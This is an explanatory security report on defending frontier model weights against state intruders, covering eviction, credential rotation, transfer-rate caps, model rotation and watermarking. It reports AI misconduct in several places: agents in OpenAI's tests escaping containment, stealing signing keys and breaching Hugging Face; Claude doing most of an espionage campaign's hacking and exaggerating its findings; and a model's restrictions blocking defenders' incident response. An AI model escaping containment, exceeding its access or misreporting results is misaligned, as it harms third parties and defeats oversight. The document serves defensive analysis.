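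Google has confirmed only a small number of victims but thinks there are probably more, according to Jones (2026), in *Chinese espionage group targets critical flaw in VMware vCenter*. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, adds that the hackers created a permanent administrator account, stole the keys that vCenter uses to sign login tokens, and forged tokens with them. Some of the servers already had a July patch for a similar flaw. The November patch closes the way in but does not cancel stolen signing keys, as Wes (2026), in *\[SIGNALS WEEKLY\] ARMORY CASTLE Turns vCenter Access Into an Identity Problem*, points out. A victim has to patch the server, replace the keys and delete the account, because skipping any of these may let the hackers back in.

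Logs can be incomplete too. In October 2026 CISA warned about a flaw in VMware's host software that let hackers with administrator rights act without leaving a record. VMware had rated it low severity, but *Chinese Hackers Quietly Used Low-Severity ESXi Logging Flaw as Zero-Day* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Chinese hackers had used it before it became public. A company that looked for footholds only in those logs could have missed some.

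### Removing the intruders

BRICKSTORM restarts or reinstalls itself if something interrupts it. Even a complete deletion would leave the hackers' other footholds, so the order in which a company removes them matters. The following sequence avoids giving new secrets to an intruder who is still there:

1. **Find the footholds.** Investigators search appliances, hosts, backups, accounts and suppliers' connections without changing anything the hackers are likely to notice.
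2. **Cut off access.** At a planned moment, the company blocks every known route at once.
3. **Clean the lowest layers.** Staff reinstall or replace appliances, firmware, hosts and management software.
4. **Rebuild the virtual servers.** They use original software or copies they have checked for hidden programs.
5. **Replace the keys and passwords.** They do this last, on clean machines, and cancel all the old ones together.

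If staff change the passwords first, hackers on the management server can read the new ones. If staff spread the changes over several weeks, the hackers can use a password that still works to steal the replacements, as may have happened with Trivy. The third step can require new equipment, because a reset may not be enough for an appliance like BeyondTrust's, where the hackers could alter files that survive it. Restoring a backup can also bring BRICKSTORM back. Mandiant sometimes found it in a backup after the hackers had deleted it from the live machine.

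Removing footholds one at a time also warns the hackers. They notice when a password or hidden program stops working, and can use another foothold to install more. In one case Mandiant investigated, they put a new copy of BRICKSTORM on a management server after the investigation had begun. They had programmed it to make no connections until a date months later, so checking only for suspicious connections before then would have missed it. In some cases the hackers also read system administrators' mailboxes, where they might have found plans for their removal. Investigators would do better to discuss such plans outside the compromised network.

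Another victim removed the hackers, but they got back in. The Hacker News (2026) describes an intrusion by VerdantBamboo, the security firm Volexity's name for a group that uses BRICKSTORM. The hackers had been inside for at least 18 months. After the first clean-up, they used stolen administrator credentials to connect to the victim's firewall, gave themselves remote access through it, and installed more malware on a storage device. They had also compromised a firewall at the company that managed the victim's IT.

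Daily Security Review's *VerdantBamboo PLENET Backdoor Sustained 18-Month M365 Intrusion*, a secondary account, reports that the hackers returned within days of the clean-up but gives no exact number. If they took three days to return and the victim repeated the same incomplete clean-up every month, they would have been out for only a tenth of the time. Changing the firewall credentials would have closed the route they used, but they might then have come in through the IT company, whose systems the victim could not clean by itself.

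A company rarely knows whether it has found every foothold. Suppose there are three, and investigators have an independent 80 percent chance of finding each one. They would find all three only 51 percent of the time, or 86 percent of the time if each chance were 95 percent. Searching for malware already seen elsewhere may not raise these chances much, because Mandiant never saw the group use the same malware sample or control address at two victims.

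Waiting until the search is complete is risky when the hackers may be copying weights. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model takes 23 days to send, so the hackers could copy all of it during a month-long investigation. The company may have to block outgoing transfers from the machines that hold the weights before it knows where the other footholds are. This would probably alert the hackers and make them harder to remove, but their return would do less damage than a completed theft.

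### Insiders, tampered hardware and suppliers

Even after a company has removed every foothold from its network, a foreign state can still use other routes, such as an employee who works for that state. RAND already counts insiders among the threats at SL3, and its experts expected bribery by the most capable states to succeed at an ordinary technology company.

Giving fewer people access helps more against recruitment than changing their credentials does. Suppose a state has an independent one-in-500 chance of recruiting each person in a given year, even if their passwords change every hour. It then has a 63 percent chance of recruiting at least one of 500 researchers. Limiting access to 50 people, as RAND recommends for direct work with the weights, lowers that chance to about 10 percent.

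Attackers can gain a foothold before the company owns a machine by altering the hardware at the factory, in a warehouse or on the way to the customer. This method suits the states at the top of RAND's scale. Rebuilding the machine reinstalls its software but leaves the altered hardware in place, so attackers may be able to read new keys as soon as the machine loads them. Mandiant's account of BRICKSTORM does not mention hardware altered before delivery, so the campaign is not evidence of how often states use this method.

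More attackers can reach suppliers. Criminals carried out the Trivy theft, while BRICKSTORM's users attacked online software providers to reach their customers. At the victim CISA described, they used an IT contractor's login to move to the management server. The victim could have changed that login, but it could not have rotated the passwords on the contractor's own network. A company can limit the damage by restricting what a contractor can access and granting that access only for the length of each job.

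### Whether the hackers needed a year

The average of 393 days shows that these hackers could stay hidden for a long time in ordinary corporate networks, but not that they needed to. In the case CISA described, they stole the first database of accounts on the day the known activity began. In another of Mandiant's example logs, they created an administrator account, installed BRICKSTORM and deleted the account within 13 minutes. Nobody was forcing them to leave, so the length of their stay mostly reflects how long the victims took to notice them. Other state hackers have worked much faster with help from AI.

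Staying also served many of the intruders' goals, because reading a lawyer's email or waiting for a route into a customer's network can remain useful for years. The same group might have moved faster if it had wanted a single large file and expected to lose access within a week. The published accounts do not report how often the victims changed their passwords or rebuilt their servers, so we cannot tell from this campaign how much a shorter reset interval would have reduced the theft.

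Extra time would still help someone stealing weights, because it allows a slower transfer. Over 393 days, a thief could send out a two-terabyte model at about 59 kilobytes per second, which is less than an ordinary video call uses. The thief would need about 770 kilobytes per second to finish in 30 days, and about 3.3 megabytes per second to finish in seven. A company that removes hackers sooner and keeps them out would force them to send data faster, which is easier to notice. If the company does not monitor outgoing data, however, a thief can send the file faster without being noticed that way.

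## The AI-run espionage campaign of 2025: how quickly attackers can return

A reset that removes every foothold only helps until the attackers get back in, and AI can help them do that sooner. The best-documented state campaign using AI took place in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and confirmed that a handful of the attacks had succeeded. It reported no theft of model weights.

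### What Claude did and what people did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. After that, they mostly approved decisions, such as whether to begin an attack, use stolen credentials or keep certain data.

Inside a victim's network, Claude collected credentials, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. In one example, it created a new account so the group could return. Replacing only the stolen credentials would have left that account working, as Cloudflare found with the account its intruder created.

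In Anthropic's two example timelines, Claude took one to four hours to examine a target, find a flaw and get in, while an operator spent two to ten minutes on the work. Copying and sorting a database took Claude another two to six hours and an operator five to 20 minutes. At the top of both ranges, an intrusion would take 30 minutes of an operator's time, so one person could supervise 16 in an eight-hour day.

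Claude also kept detailed notes, so the group could resume after an interruption without repeating earlier work. An attacker shut out by a reset would still have such notes. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer-term use.

But Claude exaggerated its findings. It sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down.

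Critics objected that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that security companies usually release, such as the attackers' internet addresses. Other companies therefore couldn't search their own networks for the group or check who was behind it. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and it has a commercial interest in presenting Claude as capable. It is the only source for both the estimate of 80 to 90 percent and the link to China. Its account of Claude's errors and the low success rate is easier to believe, because neither makes Claude look better.

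### Why a faster return weakens rotation

Rotation stops a theft if the reset comes before the attackers finish, or if they need nearly the whole interval between resets to get back in. AI can help attackers break in faster and return faster after a reset. It does less to speed up the transfer of a large file, so the return time matters most for model weights.

In the earlier example, a 30-day transfer took 90 days when the company reset everything every three days and the attackers needed two days to return. If they need only four hours, the slow end of Anthropic's first timeline, the transfer takes 32 days with the same resets.

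Returning also takes less of an operator's time. The 90-day theft required 30 entries, which at ten minutes each would take five hours of human work.

### Attack speeds and dwell times

Three security companies published new measurements of intrusion timing in 2026. CrowdStrike (2026) measured how long criminal groups took to move from the first system they entered to another. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries and includes the time from entry to data theft. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) summarises Mandiant's investigations, including dwell times.

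| What the company measured | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to a second system | 29 minutes on average | About 48 minutes | Criminal groups in 2025 (CrowdStrike) |
| Entry to data theft | 72 minutes for the fastest quarter | 285 minutes | Major incidents, October 2024 to September 2025 (Palo Alto Networks) |
| Dwell time, all cases | Median of 14 days | 11 days | Investigations in 2025 (Kutscher) |
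| Dwell time, espionage | Median of 122 days | – | Espionage cases in 2025 (Kutscher) |

The 72-minute figure describes only the fastest 25 percent of intrusions, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), though some press coverage gives it as a typical time. At the extreme, CrowdStrike saw one group reach a second system in 27 seconds, and in another intrusion data theft began within four minutes.

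In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that two China-linked groups had attacked newly disclosed flaws within 24 hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), that report covers the 12 months to June 30 and counts automated attacks for the first time, so its totals are hard to compare with those of earlier years. Mandiant estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its patch comes out. During that week, a company can reset its systems but can't install a fix for the flaw that let the attackers in.

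Intruders can move faster and still stay longer. Mandiant (2026) attributes the longer median stay largely to a subset of intruders who remain hidden, often on network appliances. BRICKSTORM's users are an extreme case, staying for more than a year on average.

All these figures come from detected intrusions. They leave out intruders who are still hidden, so the true typical dwell time is probably longer. The bias in the speed figures is harder to judge. Extortionists announce themselves, so they are easy to count, whereas a spy who copied one file in an hour and left might never appear in the data. CrowdStrike's 29-minute average also covers only criminals, and a state that wants to avoid attention may choose to move slowly.

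CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both connect the faster attacks with AI. Kutscher is more sceptical, and writes that most successful intrusions in 2025 still resulted from human and systemic failures. Mandiant reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This drop has a simpler explanation than AI, which is that the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

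### How quickly AI agents returned at OpenAI

None of these companies measured return time, but OpenAI came close to doing so by accident in July 2026. It was testing its models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, with some safeguards turned off, when AI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives a detailed timeline:

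| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of a server that supplies software to the tests. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| July 6, 01:16 | A rebuilt server comes online, and staff have blocked the flaw that gave the agents administrator rights. |
| July 7 | The tests resume. |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server. |
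| July 9 | Agents try to regain administrator rights on the server and fail. |
| July 13 | Agents use another unknown flaw to steal the key that signs the server's administrator tokens. |
| July 19 | Agents in a separate test find a copy of the key and use it to regain administrator rights. |

OpenAI had rebuilt the server, revoked credentials and fixed a known vulnerability. But the agents regained internet access within 47 hours of the rebuild, about a day after the tests resumed. Five days later, they stole the key that let them forge administrator tokens.

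Rotation could have prevented the use of the stolen key on July 19. If OpenAI had replaced the signing key daily, the copy stolen on July 13 would have been useless by then. With weekly replacement on a random day, the chance of a new key between those dates would have been about six in seven. But OpenAI did not fix the flaw that allowed the theft until July 20, so the agents might have stolen the new key too.

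OpenAI was running the agents inside its own network and had given them access to the server. An outsider, such as a foreign state, would lack that advantage and would probably have needed longer. But the agents did start from outside at Hugging Face, and they went from running code on one part of its system to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the work took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks.

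Other companies' models have these abilities too. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. A state could run an open model on its own computers, and no AI company would then see the attack, whereas Anthropic saw the one in 2025.

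The Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI during a bug hunt also started from outside. They went from investigating a software flaw to reaching an internal code repository in less than 72 hours, according to Hacktron's own account, cited in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) adds that one Claude model found the flaw but could not turn it into a reliable attack. Anthropic then released a newer model, which helped the researchers do it overnight. If a company measures how quickly attackers can return in the spring, they may therefore be able to return much faster by the autumn, even if nothing in its own network has changed.

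### AI on the defender's side

Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the 2025 campaign. OpenAI is building tools that use its models to regularly attack its own research systems, so that staff can fix flaws before an intruder finds them. Fixing a flaw quickly also makes attackers take longer to return. OpenAI took about 14 hours after receiving the report to repair its part of the problem Hacktron had found.

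AI may help rotation most by improving coverage. Ordinary software can already replace a token every hour, but somebody has to know which credentials exist and what they open. Claude worked this out for the attackers in 2025, and a company could have it do the same before a rotation. That might have shown Cloudflare that the four credentials it overlooked were still in use. This use of AI is plausible, but the public accounts of these incidents include no example of it.

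Model safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion, but when its staff tried to use a leading US company's model to respond, the model's restrictions on hacking blocked the work. They switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI also expanded a system that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign. If they cannot rule out a problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI believes the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It would not work against an outside attacker such as a foreign state, because a company cannot read the reasoning of a model that the attacker runs.

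Responding within an hour would still be valuable if other monitoring made it possible. A thief sending one megabyte per second could take only 3.6 gigabytes in that time, less than 0.2 percent of a two-terabyte model, but at one gigabyte per second they could send the whole model in 33 minutes.

There is less evidence that defenders are getting faster. Victims detected the intrusion themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's cases in 2025, up from 43 percent, but the median dwell time rose. Attackers have clearly sped up, at least the criminals that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks observe. AI's role in that was uncertain in 2025, but the incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show that it can now do in hours or days what used to take people much longer.

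### Reset intervals that would matter

The measured times can serve as rough stand-ins for the time attackers need to return after a reset. If each reset shuts them out completely, then by the FlipIt calculation, a reset interval no longer than this return time stops the theft. An interval twice the return time doubles how long the theft takes, and an interval 11 times the return time adds only 10 percent.

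| Measured time, used as the return time | Stops the theft | Doubles its duration | Adds 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron's break-in: 72 hours | 3 days | 6 days | 33 days |
| OpenAI's agents back online: about 1 day | 1 day | 2 days | 11 days |
| Spread through Hugging Face: 13 hours | 13 hours | 26 hours | 6 days |
| Entry to data theft, fastest quarter: 72 minutes | 72 minutes | 2.4 hours | 13 hours |
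| Entry to a second system, criminal average: 29 minutes | 29 minutes | 58 minutes | 5.3 hours |

The first two rows are the most relevant to an AI company because they come from attacks on one. They suggest resetting at least every few days, and preferably every day. The bottom rows describe attackers who already had a working way in, such as a stolen login. Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in logins and permissions played a significant part in nearly 90 percent of its cases, so this is common.

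Rebuilding the servers that hold the weights every four hours looked practical for a large fleet. It would stretch a 30-day transfer to 43 days if the attackers needed 72 minutes to return after each rebuild, and to 34 days if they needed 29. Hourly resets would stop the slower attackers and stretch the faster ones' transfer to 58 days. However, hourly resets are realistic only for machine-issued tokens, and none of the table's rows apply to an intruder who can capture each new token.

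## Re-encryption and model rotation: changing the stored weights themselves

Thieves can resume after a reset because they keep the pieces they have already copied. Changing the stored weights might stop those pieces from fitting with later ones. A company could re-encrypt the file with a new key, or replace the weights with different numbers that produce the same answers.

### Two layers of keys

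Cloud companies usually protect a stored file with two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The encrypted data key can be stored next to the file, while the wrapping key stays in a separate, better-protected system. To read the file, a server has that system decrypt the data key.

Key rotation normally replaces only the wrapping key, which protects the data key that encrypts the file. *Key Rotation for Authenticated Encryption*, by Everspaugh, Paterson and colleagues, explains that the owner unwraps the data key with the old wrapping key and wraps it again with a new one. This is as quick for a two-terabyte file as for a photograph, because the file and its data key don't change. For the same reason, anyone who has already copied the data key can still use it to decrypt the file.

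Some services do even less. According to AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*, AWS creates new wrapping-key material once a year by default but keeps the old material to open existing data keys, so rotation "will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key". In separate guidance, AWS advises customers not to rotate these keys unless a rule requires it, because rotation adds no security when every old version is kept. At Google, the effect depends on the product, according to Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation*. The database service Firestore rewraps its existing data keys with the new key version, but files in Cloud Storage, a more natural place for model weights, keep the version they started with.

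Full re-encryption changes the data key too. Google Cloud's *Re-encrypting data* describes decrypting the data with the old key, encrypting it with the new one, and then disabling or destroying the old key. The company has to read and rewrite the whole file. At the loading speed assumed earlier for inference servers, reading two terabytes takes ten minutes, so a company could re-encrypt the weights every night. It would also have to re-encrypt every backup and training snapshot, because the old data key still opens any copy that staff forget.

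The benefit depends on what the thief already has:

| What the thief has | After a new wrapping key, with old versions kept | After full re-encryption, with old keys destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| The data key, but not yet the file | Can still open the file | Cannot open the new file |
| The encrypted file and its wrapped data key | Can open the copy after gaining access to the key system | Cannot open the copy |
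| The encrypted file and the data key | Can open the copy | Can open the copy |
| Control of a server that runs the model | Can read the weights | Can read the weights |

Full re-encryption therefore helps in the first two cases, for example against a former employee who kept a key. In the third case the thief has everything needed to read the old copy, and the company can't change that by altering its own file. The fourth case matters most for a working model, because an inference server receives each new key automatically and an intruder there can read the decrypted weights.

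Ordinary re-encryption also exposes the weights to the machine that performs it. Everspaugh and colleagues designed ReCrypt, which lets a storage provider move data to a new key without decrypting it. Their prototype processed about 116 kilobytes per second. At that rate, re-encrypting a two-terabyte model would take about 200 days. They consider ReCrypt practical only for short pieces of data.

### How model rotation works

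Re-encrypting a model's weights never changes the decrypted values, so a thief who copies a tenth of them from a server's memory this week and another tenth next week can combine the two parts. In December 2023, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to prevent this, which he called model rotation. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of it and tests how robust it would be.

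The scheme is designed for an attacker who controls an inference server but can send data out only slowly. Every few minutes, the defender picks a random transformation of the weights, wipes the server's memory and loads the transformed version. Each version gives the same answers as the original, but pieces from different versions should not fit together.

If the thief sends one megabyte per second and the weights change every ten minutes, each version yields 600 megabytes. To copy a two-terabyte model, the thief would need pieces from more than 3,300 versions. Brown and colleagues argue that with enough mismatched pieces, rebuilding the model would cost as much as training it from scratch.

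The transformation uses a property of attention, the part of a language model that works out how much each token (a word or part of a word) should draw on the others. The model represents a token as a list of numbers, x. It multiplies x by one matrix of weights, W_Q, to get the token's query, and by another, W_K, to get its key, which has nothing to do with encryption keys. The score between tokens i and j comes from multiplying the query of one by the key of the other:

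score = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

The raised T means that rows and columns swap places. The score depends on the two matrices only through their product, W_Qᵀ W_K. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, just as 3 × 8 and 4 × 6 both make 24.

To find another pair, the defender picks a random matrix O that has an inverse, O⁻¹, which undoes its effect. The new matrices are

W_Q′ = O⁻ᵀ W_Q and W_K′ = O W_K

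where O⁻ᵀ is the inverse with its rows and columns exchanged. In the product, O and its inverse cancel:

W_Q′ᵀ W_K′ = W_Qᵀ O⁻¹ O W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

Real matrices have thousands of rows or columns, but two of each are enough to see the effect:

```
O     = |  2   1 |        O⁻ᵀ    = |  1  -1 |
        |  1   1 |                 | -1   2 |

W_Q   = |  1   2 |        W_Q′   = |  1   1 |
        |  0   1 |                 | -1   0 |

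W_K   = |  3   0 |        W_K′   = |  7   1 |
        |  1   1 |                 |  4   1 |

W_Qᵀ W_K  =  W_Q′ᵀ W_K′  =  |  3   0 |
                            |  7   1 |
```

Six of the eight weights have changed, but the product has not, so the model behaves exactly as before. If a thief took W_Q before the change and W_K′ after it, the product of the two would have rows (7, 1) and (18, 3), which gives the wrong scores. The defence relies on this mismatch.

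The same trick works on another pair of attention matrices, the value and output matrices, which determine what information a token passes on. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses such transformations for a different purpose, to make models easier to store with fewer bits per weight. Once the company has multiplied the transformation into the weights, running the model takes no extra computation.

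Loading each new version takes more resources, and needs as many spare servers as rebuilding the inference servers equally often would. A server could instead transform the weights in its own memory, but an intruder on that server might be able to read the transformation and reverse it.

### Why the pieces can still fit together

Brown and colleagues concluded that model rotation is not enough by itself, and the example shows why. The product, with rows (3, 0) and (7, 1), must be the same in every version, or the model would behave differently. An intruder on the server can read both matrices at once, since only sending them out is slow, and can calculate their product. The intruder can then use it as a common reference for pieces taken at different times.

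Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks a matrix into a set of directions and the strength of each. Because the product never changes, its decomposition is the same for every version. The attacker can use this decomposition to line the versions up, but some differences remain, so the attacker still has to do some training to get weights that work.

To find out how much, Brown and colleagues took one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with about 1.5 billion weights, and tested it inside an even smaller model. They recovered a working layer within tens of training steps, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, came back too. Relearning all the model's layers at once proved much harder.

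The second result is more encouraging for defenders, but an attacker might avoid the difficulty by recovering one layer at a time. If a model had 100 layers and each took 50 steps, recovery would take 5,000 steps, which is little work compared with training a frontier model. However, small errors in each layer might add up, and Brown and colleagues did not rebuild a whole model this way. Their experiments show that model rotation fails to protect a single layer of a small model. It is still unknown how much work it would take to rebuild an entire frontier model.

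Brown and colleagues also tried adding noise to the weights to spoil the common reference. This increased the error in the attacker's reconstruction by nearly 50 percent and lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 percent. They doubted that the gain would last, because a sophisticated attacker could filter out such simple noise. A company that spends heavily to make each model slightly better than its rivals' would also be reluctant to accept the lower score. The noise changes what the model does, so it loses the main attraction of model rotation, which was leaving the model's behaviour unchanged. They suggest looking for transformations that nobody can efficiently reverse, but do not offer one.

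Rotating the attention matrices also leaves much of the model unchanged. In the standard design, about two thirds of the weights inside the layers belong to feed-forward networks, which process each token separately after attention. Pieces of those networks would still fit together without extra work. A defender could cover them by rotating the stream of numbers that carries information from layer to layer, as van Breugel and colleagues do. This alters every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it.

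Broader changes may also be reversible. In *Secret Coordinates*, an MIT student report, Choi studies a similar idea for models whose weights are public. The publisher uses a secret key to choose one of many equivalent sets of weights, to make some kinds of editing harder for outsiders. Choi distinguishes this from encryption and notes that an attacker could try to undo it by aligning the weights with those of a related public model.

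A thief who saves one version in full does not have to match any pieces and can ignore all later versions, because every version is a complete working model. Wiping the inference server's memory would not affect a copy that the intruder had already moved to another machine inside the company. The company also needs a master copy to make new versions, and an intruder who reaches it will find weights that never change. Model rotation could therefore help only against an intruder who is confined to an inference server and has nowhere to keep a full copy.

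### Rotary position encoding

The calculation so far ignores word order. Many models represent word order with rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which divides each query and key into pairs of numbers. It treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface and turns the arrow by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models commonly use RoPE, according to *CommVQ* (2025). Brown and colleagues tested a Qwen-family model, but their algebra leaves RoPE out.

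RoPE places a turn, R, between the two matrices, so the model now uses W_Qᵀ R W_K. After the defender's change, this becomes

W_Qᵀ O⁻¹ R O W_K

O and its inverse are no longer next to each other. *MeRoTune* (2026), a paper on merging models, shows that they cancel only if O and R give the same result in either order, for every distance between tokens. A randomly chosen matrix will almost never meet this condition.

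The matrix O in the example above does not. Suppose that two tokens are far enough apart for R to be a quarter turn:

```
R  =  | 0  -1 |
      | 1   0 |

With the original weights:     W_Qᵀ R W_K    =  |  -1  -1 |

|   1  -2 |

With the changed weights:      W_Q′ᵀ R W_K′  =  | -11  -2 |

|  -4  -1 |
```

The model would calculate the wrong scores for these two tokens. It would still calculate the right score for a token compared with itself, because R makes no turn in that case. If the defender chooses a quarter turn for O instead, the scores are the same as with the original weights, because the order of two turns on a flat surface doesn't matter.

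In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved that the defender can only reorder the attention heads (the units within a layer that each calculate their own scores) and turn and rescale each pair of numbers in the queries and keys. The proof covers all possible weights except a few special cases.

In a head with 128 numbers per query, a defender without RoPE could choose a 128 × 128 matrix, which has 16,384 free numbers. RoPE reduces this to 128, with one angle and one scale for each of 64 pairs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives the same count of one free number per coordinate. RoPE does not affect the value and output matrices, so the defender still has all 16,384 free numbers there.

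The restriction also makes the attacker's task easier. Tran and colleagues developed a way to line up the weights of two separately trained models for comparison. With RoPE, matching the queries and keys of a head splits into small independent problems, one for each pair of numbers. Tran and colleagues were not studying theft, but two versions of the same model should be easier to match than two different models.

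Other features of current models restrict the defender further. In many models, several query heads share one key head, and van Breugel and colleagues note that those heads must all use the same transformation. Some models also rescale each number in the queries and keys by a learned amount before applying RoPE. If the defender leaves those amounts unchanged, *WUSH-KV* (2026) finds that in general the only remaining choice is whether to reverse the signs of each pair. Reversing signs hides very little, because a thief can still see the size of every number.

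A company with such a model would have to rely on the value and output matrices and on broader changes like rotating the stream between layers. It would also have to check each transformation against its model's exact design, because a mistake would make the model's answers worse and might not cause an obvious failure.

### A watermark that dates a stolen copy

Brown and colleagues saw more promise in marking the weights so that the company can trace a stolen copy. Their forensic watermark hides a 128-bit message in one layer of the model. The message records when the company made that copy and which data centre or server it was for.

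The watermark slightly changes a randomly chosen set of weights. Each bit of the message has its own random pattern of increases and decreases across the set. The company adds the pattern for a 1 and its opposite for a 0. To read the message, it compares the weights with each pattern. The change to any one weight is too small to notice, but the effect adds up over the whole set. The message includes extra bits that let the company correct some errors. The method adjusts the changes so that, to a first approximation, they do not affect the model's performance on a sample of text.

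Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100, an AI chip, once the weights and sample data were in memory, so a company could add a new mark whenever a server loads the model. If its servers reload every day, the mark would date a stolen copy to within a day and identify the server it came from. If a thief collected different layers over several weeks, marks in each layer could show how long the theft lasted.

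To test whether the mark would survive further training, Brown and colleagues trained a marked model on 1.2 million tokens of new text. Fewer than 3 percent of the bits were wrong afterwards, and they report recovering the full message without errors. The margin for error may be small, because a code with as few extra bits as theirs can correct only about seven errors in 511 bits, or 1.4 percent.

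That test also used little training. The same researchers used up to a billion tokens to repair models they had heavily compressed, more than 800 times as many as in the test. A thief who compresses the weights to send them faster might damage the mark both by compressing them and by repairing them afterwards. Brown and colleagues marked only one layer and did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, which a state that knew about it would surely make.

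A thief could also apply model rotation to the stolen copy, which would change the numbers that carry the mark. The weakness of model rotation would then help the company, which could line the stolen copy up with the original weights before looking for the mark.

The watermark would help investigators find and close the intruder's way in before the next model arrives, because it shows which server the copy came from and when. It might also support a lawsuit against a company that used the stolen model. It cannot stop or slow a theft, and it is less useful against a foreign state, which is unlikely to answer to a court. The developer can read the mark only from the stolen weights, not from the model's answers, and may never obtain those weights if a state runs the model only on its own secure computers.

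## The SL5 draft standard: limiting how fast data can leave

A reset can only interrupt a theft in progress. Brown and colleagues' example model has 1.8 trillion weights and fills 3.6 terabytes. A thief could send it over an open connection of 10 gigabits per second in 48 minutes. If the thief first compressed it 32-fold, an extreme case that Brown and colleagues consider possible, the transfer would take 90 seconds. Cutting the intruder's dwell time from a year to a day would not save the model, because a day is 30 times as long as even the slower transfer.

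If a cap on how fast data can leave made the same file take six months to transfer, a company that removed the intruder after a day would lose less than 1 percent of it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose such a cap in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of rules for protecting models against the most capable states.

### Weight enclaves and the hardware cap

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The draft's six authors include the leads of the task force's network and machine security teams, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 people work on the technical side, including government specialists and security engineers from AI companies. The draft's acknowledgements list security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI's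 security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, with a note that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a set of additions to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips.

The proposed SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. It contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks that hold the weights and every system that has to read them. Each enclave is in a single facility, and its computers run only code that staff have tested and signed. Nobody can write and run code there interactively. Most research, including experiments that AI models design and run themselves, happens in the rest of the SL5 network.

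Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave per second. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to prevent the theft of weights "even if attempts go undetected". Rotation fails if the company misses a foothold, and monitoring fails if nobody notices the intruder. But the hardware limit slows an intruder with ten hidden footholds as much as an intruder with one, provided that all data leaving the enclave has to pass through that hardware.

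The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately needs to leave. The draft suggests keeping that data small by moving data-heavy systems into the enclave, or by sending out only the model's final answer without its written reasoning. The model could also send out a short plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave would carry out.

The draft also covers research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, but a cap on outgoing data does little to protect small secrets. A thief could send a few pages describing a new training method through almost any cap.

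### Keys and credentials in the draft

The draft sets no interval for rotating keys or credentials, and focuses on where keys are stored and who can use them. AI chips in an enclave must store their keys in a separate component that the surrounding computer cannot read. The manufacturer also builds an identity key into each chip, for example by burning it into tiny fuses. A company could not rotate this key without replacing the chip.

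Under the draft, companies decide which sensitive actions need approval from two people, with emphasis on those involving the weights or the keys protecting them. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must have the highest of five clearance levels. NIST's commentary, which the draft reprints, suggests rotating this duty among staff to make collusion harder.

Data would also stay encrypted until it was inside the AI chip, and the chip would block the host computer from reading its memory. This could stop intruders who control the host, as BRICKSTORM's users did, from reading the data. Current chips do not meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor to help isolate their memory, and commercial chips are not built to resist physical attacks.

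Thiergart and colleagues set no rotation interval, but this does not mean they reject rotation. They expect companies to apply most of the controls in existing high-security standards too, and a company can change its password schedule in a week, whereas a new chip takes years. Their main defence against an undetected intruder is still the cap on how fast data can leave.

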